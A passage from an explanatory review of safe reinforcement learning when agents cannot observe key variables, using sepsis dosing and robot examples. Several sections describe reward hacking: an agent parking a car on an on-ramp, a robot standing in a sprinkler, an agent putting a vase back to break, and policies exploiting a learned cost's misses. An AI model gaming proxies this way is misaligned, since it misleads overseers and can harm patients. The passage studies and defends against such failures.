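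A designer can therefore compute the cost in training from a variable that the deployed policy never receives. A simulator has access to its own true state, and a hospital could use a laboratory result that arrives days after the treatment. But the policy can respond only to the average cost over all the states that fit the same history:

average cost of action a after history h = Σ P(s | h) c(s, a)

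The agent's *belief* is the set of probabilities P(s | h). Training can teach the policy that a dose is dangerous for one in five patients with a given history, but not which patients those are.

### One dose for two kinds of patient

Suppose 20% of patients are vulnerable to a high dose of a drug, and nothing in the agent's input identifies them. The high dose has a reward of 1 for every patient, and the low dose has a reward of 0. The high dose has a safety cost of 1 if the patient is vulnerable, and the hospital limits the expected cost to 0.1.

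An agent that gives the high dose with probability p has an average reward of p and an expected cost of 0.2p. Its best choice is p = 0.5, which meets the limit exactly. Yet each vulnerable patient faces a 50% chance of harm, and half of the robust patients miss a treatment that would have been safe. As in the one-state example, an agent that can't randomise gets a reward of 0, which is one reason Hogewind and colleagues favour policies that randomise.

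Now suppose a test reveals each patient's type before treatment.

| Limit on expected harm | Risk to each vulnerable patient | Best reward without the test | Best reward with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

If the limit stays at 0.1, the test doesn't help the vulnerable patients. The agent gives the high dose to every robust patient and to half of the vulnerable ones, which is as many as the limit allows, because the reward is 1 for them too. The test does reduce how much reward the agent must give up to bring their risk to zero, from all of it to 0.2. But the hospital has to lower the limit for the test to make these patients safer.

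Real tests are sometimes wrong. If the test detects 90% of vulnerable patients and wrongly flags 10% of robust ones, a negative result lowers the probability that a patient is vulnerable from 20% to 2.7%, and a positive result raises it to 69%. Giving the high dose only after a negative result yields a reward of 0.74 and an expected harm of 0.02.

### Keeping a distance from an unseen obstacle

Without a test, a designer can still make the agent more cautious with everyone. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) tried this with a simulated robot arm that has to reach a goal past two upright pillars. The policy receives the position and velocity of the arm's tip and the goal's position, but nothing about the pillars. Their usual positions are the same in every episode, so the policy can learn them by trial and error, although each pillar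 drifts by up to 15 mm. Hao trained the policy with pillars of radius 30 mm and tested it with radii of up to 55 mm.

The basic reward subtracts 0.2 for each step inside a pillar, which the simulated arm can pass through. This collision penalty is zero outside the pillar, whether the arm is 1 mm or 100 mm away. The reward also subtracts 0.05 for every step, so the agent has a reason to take the shortest path, and the shortest collision-free path grazes the pillar. A limit on collisions wouldn't secure any clearance either, because a path that only grazes the pillar already has a collision penalty of zero.

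Hao added a penalty that starts before contact. When the arm's tip is x mm from a pillar's surface, with x between 0 and 80, the penalty is

1.5 × ((80 − x) / 80)²

This comes to 1.5 at the surface, 0.375 at 40 mm and nothing at 80 mm. Over 30 training runs with each reward, the averages were:

| | Collision penalty only | With the clearance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest clearance, radius 30 mm | 9.6 mm | 47.9 mm |
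| Reached the goal without a collision, radius 30 mm | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| Same, radius 35 mm | 69.3% | 94.3% |
| Same, radius 55 mm | 9.5% | 89.4% |

The two rewards also differed in a penalty for passing over the pillars, but the arm never went high enough to incur it. Removing only the clearance penalty gave results about as bad as removing both penalties.

The policy stayed about 78 mm from the pillars' centres whatever their radius, which left a clearance of 22.9 mm at the largest size. Keeping this distance made the arm's path about 19% longer. It works only if the pillars stay in roughly the same place, because the policy cannot avoid a moved pillar it has no information about.

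Raising the collision penalty was much less effective. With a penalty of 10, 50 times the original, the average clearance was 17.3 mm, and the arm reached the goal safely in 18.0% of episodes at the largest radius. Letting the policy observe the pillars was not enough either. Without the clearance penalty, an agent that received their positions and its distance from their surfaces still collided in 83.1% of episodes at the largest radius, compared with 90.4% for the agent that received neither. The shape of the cost was therefore a problem even when the agent could observe the pillars. Hao did not test any constrained method, so nobody yet knows how well a limit on a clearance-based cost would work here.

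A penalty that starts when MAP falls below 65 mmHg is also flat above its threshold. It is zero for a patient at 66 and for a patient at 80, so it gives the agent no incentive to keep a margin for someone whose organs need a pressure of 70. A penalty that starts to rise below 75 would give the agent that incentive, but it would also lead to more vasopressor for patients who don't need it.

### Inferring the state from past observations

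An agent can do better than a fixed margin if its history contains information about the unsafe variable. For example, a robot can no longer see a hazard it has just driven past, but an earlier image shows where it was. Safe SLAC, which Hogewind and colleagues introduced in 2022, compresses past images and actions into 232 numbers called the *latent state*. A neural network learns to produce numbers that help predict the next image, the reward and the cost.

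The earlier SLAC method did not predict the cost. Predicting it encourages the latent state to keep information that helps foresee danger. Another network, the *safety critic*, estimates the future cost from the latent state, and the policy trains with a Lagrange multiplier on that estimate. The policy needs the true cost only during training and can then run on images alone.

Earlier work adjusted the multiplier using the safety critic's estimates. Hogewind and colleagues found that in their setting, the errors in those estimates were large enough to prevent the agent from learning a safe policy, so they used the actual cost of each training episode instead.

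In tests on six simulated tasks, with a cost limit of 25 per episode and three training runs per task, Safe SLAC learned policies within the limit on all but one. On that task, which used a four-legged robot, the cost ended slightly above 25. Tripling the learning rate of the multiplier made that robot much safer but reduced its reward.

In another task, the robot has to push a box that blocks its camera. The policy stayed safe but made little progress, while older methods that used sensor readings instead of images received much more reward. The latent state can't recover information that the observations never contained. In the dosing example, a history would help only if vulnerable patients had already responded differently to something the agent did.

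### Costs that depend on the past

In Safe SLAC, the cost depends on the current state, which the agent has to infer. Some dangers, such as an abrupt change of dose, exist only as a pattern over time. A cost that depends on such a pattern is *non-Markovian*, which is why the Constraint Transformer takes the treatment history as input.

Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, trained simulated robots under such rules. In one task, a robot may spend at most 3 of the last 20 steps (15%) outside a safe zone. A step outside is therefore acceptable if the robot has recently stayed inside, but breaks the rule if it has already spent three of those steps outside.

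The learning algorithm starts with about 400,000 trajectories per task, which a script has labelled safe or unsafe, but it never receives the rule itself. A recurrent network reads each trajectory and updates a summary of the past at every step. It uses the summary, the state and the action to predict the probability that the step is safe. The product of these probabilities is the predicted probability that the whole trajectory is safe. The trained network classified 97–99% of trajectories correctly.

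The policy also receives the summary. To test whether this matters, Low and Kumar trained a version in which the cost still depended on the history but the policy and its value estimates did not. It did worse in three tasks but was decent in most of the others. They suggest that the current state often reveals something about the past. For instance, a robot far outside the safe zone has probably been outside for several steps.

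The method aims for at least 90% of trajectories to obey the rule. Low and Kumar require the average logarithm of the predicted safety to be at least log 0.9, or −0.105, which is stricter than requiring an average predicted safety of 0.9. Suppose 95% of trajectories have a predicted safety of 1 and the other 5% have 0.01. The average is 0.95, which is above 0.9, but the average logarithm is −0.23, so training has to continue. A version that used the ordinary average missed the 90% target in all seven robot tasks.

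Low and Kumar's later method, TraCeS (2025), is for cases where nobody can specify either a cost or a limit. The program receives only a label for each trajectory, or part of one, and has to work out how much each step contributed to that label. It estimates the probability that the trajectory is still safe before and after each step. The second probability divided by the first is the step's *safety credit*, and the negative logarithm of the credit is the step's cost. If a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.38, its credit is 0.4 and its cost is 0.92. If the probability doesn't change, the cost is zero.

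TraCeS kept the average true cost below a concealed limit of 25 in all 12 simulated tasks. A simpler model that learned a limit and a fixed cost for each state and action reached an average cost of 284 in one running task. Low and Kumar describe the returns of TraCeS as close to those of a Lagrangian method that was given the true cost and limit. That is generous for some tasks, since TraCeS's return was 13% lower for a four-legged robot and 21% lower for HalfCheetah.

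The learned cost usually peaked just after the running total of true cost passed 25. The 26th unsafe step then has a far higher learned cost than the 10th, although both have a true cost of 1. An agent can use such a cost because it also receives the summary and can tell when the limit is near. A clinician looking at the same curve might wrongly conclude that the last dose did most of the harm.

These tests are also easier than the 2024 tests in that the true cost of each step depended only on the current state and action, so the past mattered only through the running total. They therefore don't show whether TraCeS could learn a rule about abrupt changes in dose.

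### Learning how one patient responds

Sometimes the agent observes the current state well enough but doesn't know how the world will respond to its actions. Two patients with the same blood pressure can react very differently to the same dose. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand et al., 2025) studies this problem in robots. The robots' mass, friction, damping and inertia, and the strength of gravity, vary between episodes, and the agent never receives the values.

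The agent infers the hidden variables by comparing its predictions with what happens. Before training, a neural network learns a set of basis functions g₁, …, g_k from 1,000 recorded episodes. The predicted next state is a weighted sum, b₁g₁ + … + b_k g_k, and the agent chooses the weights that best fit the transitions it has recently observed.

A medical version with one weight would predict that mean arterial pressure (MAP) rises by b times the dose. If doses of 0.1 and 0.2 µg/kg/min raise one patient's MAP by 10 and 19 mmHg, the best fit is b = 96. If the same doses raise another patient's MAP by only 3 and 5 mmHg, the best fit is b = 26. The agent can add b to its input and treat the two patients differently.

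Kwon and colleagues also use the weights in a *shield*, a filter that checks actions before the agent carries them out. When the robot is near a hazard, the shield predicts where several candidate actions from the policy would lead, then allows a margin for error based on how wrong recent predictions have been. With 100 past errors and an allowed failure rate of 2%, the standard method bases this margin on the 99th smallest error. Their version also keeps adjusting the margin as conditions change. The shield chooses among the actions that still look safe, or takes the least dangerous one if none does.

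The experiments used two robots on four tasks each, with three training runs. During training, the hidden parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7. The final test added obstacles and used values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. The shield, combined with a training term discouraging actions that incur cost, balanced return and safety better than six existing methods, even though those methods received the true parameters. However, all methods had to train with a cost limit of zero, which puts Lagrangian methods at a disadvantage, as in the ROSARL experiments. The new method took 5% to 45% longer per episode than its base algorithm.

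A theorem bounds the long-run share of unsafe steps at δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the failure rate of the predictions and ε reflects how often the shield can't find a safe action. If δ is 2% and ε is 5%, the bound is 6.9%. But the theorem restricts ε only to values between 0 and 1, and at 1 the bound is 100%, so the guarantee is useful only where a safe action is nearly always available.

Applying this to vasopressors is also difficult because the agent learns how a patient responds by giving the drug. If a patient can't tolerate any amount, the first dose both reveals this and harms them. A smaller first dose does less harm, but its effect is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

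A shield can instead block any action that might be unsafe in a state the agent can't rule out. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, build one that tracks the set of possible states. Their shield needs to know which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. For example, it would block switching on a light until the agent could rule out a gas leak. Carr and colleagues found that an agent given the set of possible states but no shield still made unsafe choices.

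In the dosing example, such a shield would block the high dose for everyone, even patients who test negative, because the test is imperfect and they still have a 2.7% chance of being vulnerable. This protects every vulnerable patient but reduces the reward from 0.74 to 0.

### When clinicians act on things nobody recorded

Offline learning adds another problem, because the people who made the recorded decisions may have known more than the record contains. A doctor might notice mottled skin or growing confusion and raise the dose without recording why. Statisticians call the unrecorded sign an *unobserved confounder*, because it influences both the treatment and the outcome.

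Suppose 2,000 patients have identical records. Half of them are deteriorating in a way that the clinicians can see, and the clinicians give most of these patients a high dose. In this example the high dose lowers mortality in both groups:

| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating | 900 patients, 40% die | 100 patients, 60% die |
| Stable | 100 patients, 5% die | 900 patients, 10% die |
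| What the record shows | 1,000 patients, 36.5% die | 1,000 patients, 15% die |

A program that learns a cost by predicting death from the record would assign 0.365 to the high dose and 0.15 to the low dose, wrongly attributing the effect of the illness to the treatment. The previous section described a similar error with episode labels, but there the data included low blood pressure, and finer labels could separate its effect from the drug's. Here even a perfect classifier would make the error, and more records of the same kind would only increase its confidence.

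If an agent followed this cost and gave everyone the low dose, mortality would rise from 25.8% under the clinicians to 35%. A world model trained on the same records wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would also predict that the high dose is deadlier.

Inferring the cost from the clinicians' choices avoids attributing the deaths to the drug, but it doesn't recover what the clinicians saw. They gave the high dose to half of a group of patients who look identical in the record. A policy that matches this frequency gives it to a random half, including some patients the clinicians would not have given it to, and mortality is 28.8%.

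A latent state can help if the unrecorded sign affects data that is recorded, for example if worried doctors order more blood tests. Otherwise the hospital has to start recording the sign or assign doses at random within a range that clinicians consider acceptable. Random assignment would remove the link between the sign and the dose, so in this example the measured mortality would be 22.5% with the high dose and 35% with the low one, even if nobody recorded the sign.

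## How is a penalty checked against the variables it should capture?

Fang and colleagues checked their learned cost by plotting it against NEWS2 and MAP. The cost rises when NEWS2 is very high and when MAP leaves its normal range. They conclude that a simple reward is enough when paired with this cost. They give no statistic for how closely the cost follows either measurement. They also don't state which patients the plotted values come from, or report a test on patients kept out of training.

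The network that computes the cost receives MAP and the components of NEWS2 as inputs, since both are in the patient's state. The plots are therefore evidence that the cost uses these inputs, or others correlated with them, but they can't show that it captures a danger missing from its inputs.

SOFA is also an input, and it already includes a coarse measure of MAP. A cost that depended only on SOFA would also tend to be high for patients with low MAP or a high NEWS2, because the sickest patients often have both along with a high SOFA score. A rise in cost at abnormally high MAP would be harder to explain by SOFA alone, since SOFA doesn't distinguish between MAP values above 70.

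A cost that stayed flat or fell as NEWS2 rose would have failed the check, but many poor costs would pass.

### Withholding a variable from training

A stricter test is to remove a variable from the cost's input, retrain the cost, and compare its output with the removed variable. For MAP, the researchers would also have to remove the other blood pressure readings, which nearly determine it, and the SOFA score, which is partly calculated from it. If the new cost still rises as MAP falls, it has learned to detect the danger from other signs, such as rising lactate.

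A failure would be harder to interpret, because the original cost does receive MAP and may use it correctly. The test uses MAP as a stand-in for dangers that nobody recorded. MAP probably makes the test easier to pass, since hospitals record it because clinicians already know how much depends on it, and many other measurements respond to it. An unrecorded danger may affect fewer measurements.

### Counting misses and false alarms

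Suppose researchers take 1,000 recorded states, of which 100 are unsafe by a standard that played no part in training the cost, such as a new organ injury the next day. They flag a state if its cost is above some threshold:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The cost flags 90% of the 100 unsafe states and 10% of the 900 safe ones. That is 90 states from each group, so half of the flags are false alarms. Of the 820 unflagged states, 10 are unsafe, or 1.2%.

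That last figure is imprecise because it is based on only ten misses. If the states were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The real uncertainty is probably larger because one stay contributes up to 18 non-independent windows, so the 1,000 states may come from as few as 56 patients.

Good detection rates don't show that the cost adds anything to the reward. Take a cost that flags every state with a high SOFA and nothing else:

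| | States | MAP below 65 | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High SOFA | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Low SOFA | 100 | 10 | 0 |

Among patients with the same SOFA level, this cost never separates low pressure from normal pressure. A plot against MAP would still look encouraging, because the cost flags 60 of the 70 low-pressure states (86%) and only 40 of the other 130 (31%). Researchers can detect the problem by comparing costs across states with equal SOFA but different MAP. They can also predict deaths among held-out patients from SOFA alone, then from SOFA and the cost together, and check whether adding the cost improves the prediction.

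An average can also conceal a group of patients for whom the cost works badly. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 states belong to patients whose organs need an unusually high blood pressure, and all ten misses are among them:

| | Unsafe states detected | Safe states flagged | Unflagged states that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a higher pressure | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 10 of 82 (12%) |
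| Everyone else | 80 of 80 | 82 of 820 | 0 of 738 (0%) |

A cost is *calibrated* across groups if the same cost implies the same risk in each group. Here a low cost means no danger for most patients and a one-in-eight chance of danger for the rest. If the state doesn't include the variable that distinguishes the two groups, retraining the cost on the same inputs won't fix the miscalibration. Researchers can find the problem only if they have that variable for at least some patients.

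### When the policy goes looking for the misses

The 1.2% figure holds for the clinicians who produced the records. It depends on how often their patients reached each state, and patients treated under a new policy will reach different ones. If a policy's patients spent half their time in unsafe states, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 10% of the unflagged states would be unsafe.

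Training can also lower the detection rate. The penalty discourages only the unsafe states that the cost flags, so any reward available in the unsafe states it misses becomes relatively more attractive. For example, a patient's organs may need a blood pressure of 70 while a vasopressor holds it at 75. SOFA counts the drug as a sign of illness. If the agent withdraws it and the pressure settles at 66, the SOFA reward improves and a cost that applies only below 65 stays at zero, even though the pressure is now too low for this patient.

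A policy might avoid all flagged states but visit the ten unsafe states that were not flagged ten times as often as the clinicians did, relative to the other unflagged states. Then 100 of every 910 visits would be unsafe, or 11%. If it visited them 81 times as often, half would be unsafe. The policy never visits a flagged state in either case, so a limit on visits to flagged states would not detect the increase.

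Researchers therefore need to repeat the count on states that the trained policy visits. In a simulator, they can run the policy and label the results. With hospital records, they can only select time windows in which a clinician did what the policy recommends, and these leave out the unfamiliar situations where the penalty is most likely to be wrong.

### How far a correlation reaches

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, include this dependence on the recorded policy in their definition of a proxy. A reward is an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 across the states and actions visited by a *base policy*, such as typical human behaviour. Outside those states and actions, the two rewards may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

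In one example, the true objective is short commuting times and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. An agent that controls some of the cars discovers that it can raise the average speed by parking one on a motorway on-ramp, which blocks the cars behind it and lets the motorway traffic flow fast. Human drivers rarely do this, so the correlation under human driving gives no information about how speed and commuting time relate when a car blocks the ramp.

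Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the true reward. Call a policy's improvement over the base policy its gain, measured in standard deviations of the relevant reward under the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Here χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. Each state-action pair has a ratio, the new policy's frequency of visits divided by the base policy's, and χ² is the average of this ratio over the new policy's visits, minus 1. It is zero if the two policies behave identically. If the new policy spends half its time in a situation that makes up 1% of the base policy's visits, the ratio for that situation is 50.

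To prove the bound, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and define the error as the proxy minus r times the true reward. Under the base policy, this error has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy changes the mean error by at most the error's standard deviation times √χ², and rearranging gives the bound.

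The bound requires that the new policy never does anything the base policy never did. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, explain why. In a situation with no visits from the base policy, the correlation places no restriction on the true reward, which could be arbitrarily bad. They also derive a sharper bound by finding the worst true reward that is consistent with the known correlation:

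true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

Both bounds apply to the 1,000 states. The true reward is −1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and the proxy is −1 in a flagged state and 0 elsewhere. Their correlation in the records is 0.62. The three policies below avoid every flagged state, so they all have the same proxy gain.

| Visits to missed states, relative to other unflagged states | Unsafe share | χ² | Most that Laidlaw and colleagues' bound allows | Most that Liu and colleagues' bound allows |
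|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the records | 1.2% | 0.22 | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| 10 times as often | 11% | 1.2 | 28% | 24% |
| 81 times as often | 50% | 24 | No limit | No limit |

The sharper bound is exact in the first row because the policy differs from the clinicians only in avoiding flagged states. Both bounds no longer guarantee an improvement on the clinicians' 10% once the policy visits the missed states a little over four times as often as the clinicians do. The policy actually does worse than the clinicians only when it visits those states more than nine times as often.

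The χ² divergence is useful to a hospital because it rises even if nobody knows which states the cost misses, so it can give a warning when the cost does not. To estimate it, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart and calculate the divergence from its output. For sepsis, the new policy's visits would have to come from a simulator or a world model.

A policy can be good even when its value of the bound is low. For any correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards, but no policy can raise the bound above zero.

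### Staying close to the base policy in practice

Based on the bound, Laidlaw and colleagues train with a penalty, subtracting λ√χ² from the proxy return. The coefficient λ should be larger when the correlation is weaker. They compared this with the usual method for language models, which uses the KL divergence to penalise differences between the two policies' action probabilities. The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs at its best coefficient. Higher is better.

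| | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL on action probabilities | χ² on states and actions visited | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
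| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone led to reward hacking in all five environments, even though the proxy correlated with the true reward under each base policy. The χ² penalty prevented this in every environment. It achieved 86% of the improvement available from training on the true reward in insulin dosing, but only 11% in the pandemic problem. Staying close to the base policy also rules out good behaviour that the base policy rarely shows.

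The insulin result matters most for sepsis. In that experiment, the proxy reward emphasised the cost of insulin, and a policy could stay close to the base policy's action probabilities by giving slightly less at each step. The small differences accumulated until the patient's glucose was far outside the healthy range. As a simpler example, suppose one policy has a 1% chance per window of letting a patient deteriorate and another has a 2% chance. They look almost identical in any one window, but over 18 windows the chance of deterioration is 17% for the first and 30% for the second. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty in a very broad class based on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

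Choosing the coefficient λ remains a problem, because the best value was chosen using the true reward. In the traffic environment, reducing λ to a quarter of that value brought back the parked cars, with a true reward of −54.35 thousand. In theory, λ can be set from the correlation, but measuring the correlation requires the true reward on at least some recorded data.

### Applying the bound to a penalised reward

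With a penalty, the proxy is the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ is the penalty coefficient. The relevant correlation is between this proxy and the true objective. A cost helps, in the sense of the bound, if it raises that correlation.

Suppose the true objective is organ function minus the harm from low pressure, and the two vary equally and independently in the records. The reward measures organ function perfectly and ignores harm, so its correlation with the true objective is 0.71. Now add a cost that has a correlation of 0.62 with harm, like the flags above, and none with organ function. After scaling the cost to vary as much as the reward, the correlation with the true objective depends on the coefficient:

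| Penalty coefficient | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true objective | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

An imperfect cost improves the proxy at a moderate coefficient but makes it worse at a large one, because errors in the cost start to dominate. This complicates the use of a Lagrange multiplier, which responds to the cost limit rather than the correlation. Researchers should therefore measure the correlation at the final multiplier. Laidlaw and colleagues make a related criticism, arguing that constrained methods move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights.

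A learned cost that is accurate on recorded data is guaranteed to correlate with the true cost on that data. Laidlaw and colleagues' result gives a correlation of at least 0.9 if the mean squared error is at most 10% of the true cost's variance. The guarantee applies only to the distribution the data came from.

In sepsis treatment, the clinicians' policy is the base policy, and the bound depends on combinations of state and action. The best policy that Fang and colleagues trained never recommended more than 0.11 µg/kg/min of vasopressor. Low doses are common in hospitals but presumably rare for patients in deep shock, so such a policy could differ greatly from the clinicians' policy without recommending any dose that is unusual in itself. Survival is also known only once per patient, so researchers would have to estimate each patient's chance of survival from each state before they could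 measure a correlation window by window.

### Changing one variable in a simulator

Tests on recorded data don't establish whether the cost responds to a variable or to something correlated with it. In a simulator, researchers can change the variable and observe how the cost changes. The quick way is to edit one number in a patient's state, such as lowering MAP from 75 to 55, and recompute the cost. This shows how the network responds to that input, but it can create an impossible patient whose other readings still match a MAP of 75. A better test lowers MAP within the simulation, lets the patient's other readings adjust, and checks whether the cost rises before the harm occurs.

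*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) provides a sepsis simulator, built from MIMIC-III records, that would suit this test, although the paper doesn't use it to examine a learned cost. The simulator combines simplified equations of physiology with a neural network that corrects them. Each of 770 patients has a separate model, and 70 of the patients are excluded from training for policies meant for groups of patients. The reward is based on SOFA, with a deduction for vasopressor use. Lactate is a separate safety measure, and time counts as safe while it is below 4 mmol/L.

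Their results show the two measures moving apart. One comparison is between policies that make decisions at fixed intervals and policies that choose when to make the next decision:

| Policy trained for | Average SOFA, fixed timing | Average SOFA, chosen timing | Safe time, fixed timing | Safe time, chosen timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patient | 6.41 | 6.20 | 97.5% | 96.0% |
| A group of similar patients | 7.23 | 7.16 | 91.5% | 88.4% |
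| All patients | 7.96 | 7.45 | 89.2% | 89.4% |

Choosing the timing lowered average SOFA in all three cases but also reduced safe time in the first two. Someone who checked only SOFA would have preferred it every time. However, the differences are small, each policy comes from a single training run, and safe time varied widely between patients. The table is therefore better evidence that the two measures can disagree than of which timing is safer.

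Wang and colleagues also used the simulator to test whether training on safe data produces safe policies. They trained several methods on data from a policy that had kept lactate below 4 the entire time in a test on ten patients. DQN, a standard method, kept it there only 84% of the time when trained on each patient's own data. Guarded CQL, which penalises choices that the data poorly support, did so 99.9% of the time. It also stayed closer to the policy that had generated the data, which is desirable under Laidlaw and colleagues' theory. But when trained on data pooled from many patients, Guarded CQL kept lactate below 4 only about 90% of the time.

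A test can also miss dangers that its safety measure leaves out. In a second simulator, for patients with acute low blood pressure, the target range for mean arterial pressure (MAP) is 65 to 80 mmHg, but the safe-time measure considers only the lower limit. Under one fixed-timing policy trained for a group of patients, MAP averaged 81.0 mmHg, above the target range. Safe time was 76.6%, almost the same as the 77.8% under a policy trained on individual patients, where MAP averaged 69.5 mmHg. A cost that matched this safety measure perfectly would therefore miss the danger of excessive pressure.

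The simulated patients are also approximations. Wang and colleagues compared the simulated course of illness with the recorded one for one representative patient. The normalised error was 0.85 for a model of all patients and 0.31 for the patient's own model, which they had fitted to that same record. The patient's own model also has to predict the effects of treatments the patient never received, and those predictions depend on the simplified equations and on how the neural network extrapolates.

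### Tests where the right answer is known

In artificial environments, researchers can write the true objective and hide it from the agent. In the AI Safety Gridworlds, which Leike and colleagues introduced in 2017, the agent trains on a visible reward, and researchers judge it by a hidden performance function.

The tomato-watering robot in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments comes from this collection. The true reward depends on how many tomatoes the robot has watered. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. Because the researchers know the true reward, they can measure exactly how much of it the robot loses by standing there. They can also tell that training directly on the true reward didn't find the best policy, since it scored only 8.54 while the regularised policy scored 9.17.

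Benchmarks for ICRL test a learned cost in the same way. Researchers write a constraint, train expert agents that obey it, and give the learning algorithm only the demonstrations and the reward. They then count how often the resulting policy breaks the hidden constraint. CleaningGridWorld allows a stricter comparison because an exact identity links the proxy, the true reward and the cost.

Testing the policy and testing the cost can give different results. For example, the policies that Low and Kumar trained with TraCeS stayed within the hidden limit, but the learned cost identified dangerous steps poorly.

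Tests with known answers are simpler than real problems. The experts in an ICRL benchmark obey the written constraint because the researchers trained them to, whereas clinicians may avoid a treatment because it is expensive. In a larger problem, the "true" objective may itself be a proxy. For the language model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. They didn't train a comparison policy on the larger model because they found that, with enough optimisation, a policy could hack it too.

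### Estimating outcomes from hospital records

The final test of a penalty is whether fewer real patients die. Researchers who can't try the new policy estimate this from records, often by *importance sampling*, which reweights recorded patients to resemble those the new policy would have treated. For each time window, they divide the probability that the new policy would give the recorded treatment by the probability that the clinicians would. A patient's weight is the product of these ratios. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) also divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, which makes the estimate more stable.

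The product quickly reduces the number of patients who contribute to the estimate. Suppose a policy always recommends one dose and clinicians choose the same dose 70% of the time. The probability that a patient's treatment matches the policy in all 18 windows is 0.7¹⁸, or 0.16%. Among the 6,275 patients in Fang and colleagues' validation set, about ten would match and the rest would have a weight of zero. If those ten had equal weights, one more death would raise the estimated mortality by ten percentage points. With 50% agreement, the expected number of matching patients would be 0.02.

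A *doubly robust* (DR) estimator combines the weights with a model that predicts outcomes. With enough data, it is accurate if either the outcome model or the estimate of the clinicians' probabilities is right. Fang and colleagues used both estimators, and their policy ranked best under WIS and worst under DR. The two methods estimate the same quantity, so at least one ranking must be wrong.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman and colleagues warned that noisy estimates, confounding, and the way researchers summarise a patient's history can all make such evaluations misleading. Larger databases reduce the noise but not the confounding. In the earlier example of 2,000 patients with identical records, WIS and DR would both estimate 15% mortality for a policy that gives everyone the low dose, when the true figure is 35%.

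## What can go wrong when safety rests on a penalty?

A penalty protects only against harms that someone wrote into it or that a program learned from data. Any other harm remains an omitted variable, and the agent may cause it to gain reward. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and caught it. A designer who assumed that people sleep in beds would have had no reason to penalize this, and the problem emerged only once people in Asia were using the robot.

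Researchers have tried to protect things that nobody has specified, either by penalising change in general or by treating the written reward as incomplete evidence of what the designer wants.

### Penalising change of any kind

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study *impact penalties*, which charge the agent for changing its surroundings without listing the bad changes. At each step the agent receives

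r − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where β is the penalty coefficient and d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline. The designer has to choose both the baseline and the measure, and a poor choice can make the agent behave worse than it would with no penalty.

Measuring a penalty from the starting state, the obvious baseline, can make an agent prevent changes it didn't cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. Without a penalty, the agent usually left the dish alone and scored 0.8, where 1 is the desired behaviour. With a penalty on options lost relative to the starting state, it took the dish off the belt and scored 0, because the penalty counted the customer eating the sushi as an irreversible change.

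Another baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing all along. In a test of this baseline, a vase on a conveyor belt will break unless the agent removes it. The agent gets a reward for removing the vase, but an intact vase then counts as a deviation from the baseline, in which it breaks. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

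The *stepwise inaction* baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent receives one penalty for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. To catch delayed effects, the program also simulates what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this baseline.

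For the measure, Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability*:

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

R(x, s) runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the agent can reach s from x more easily. If an action puts one of ten states out of reach, d is 0.1, and if it puts six out of reach, d is 0.6. A cruder measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state. It is 1 in both cases if the agent cannot return, so an agent that has to break one vase gets no additional penalty for breaking a hundred.

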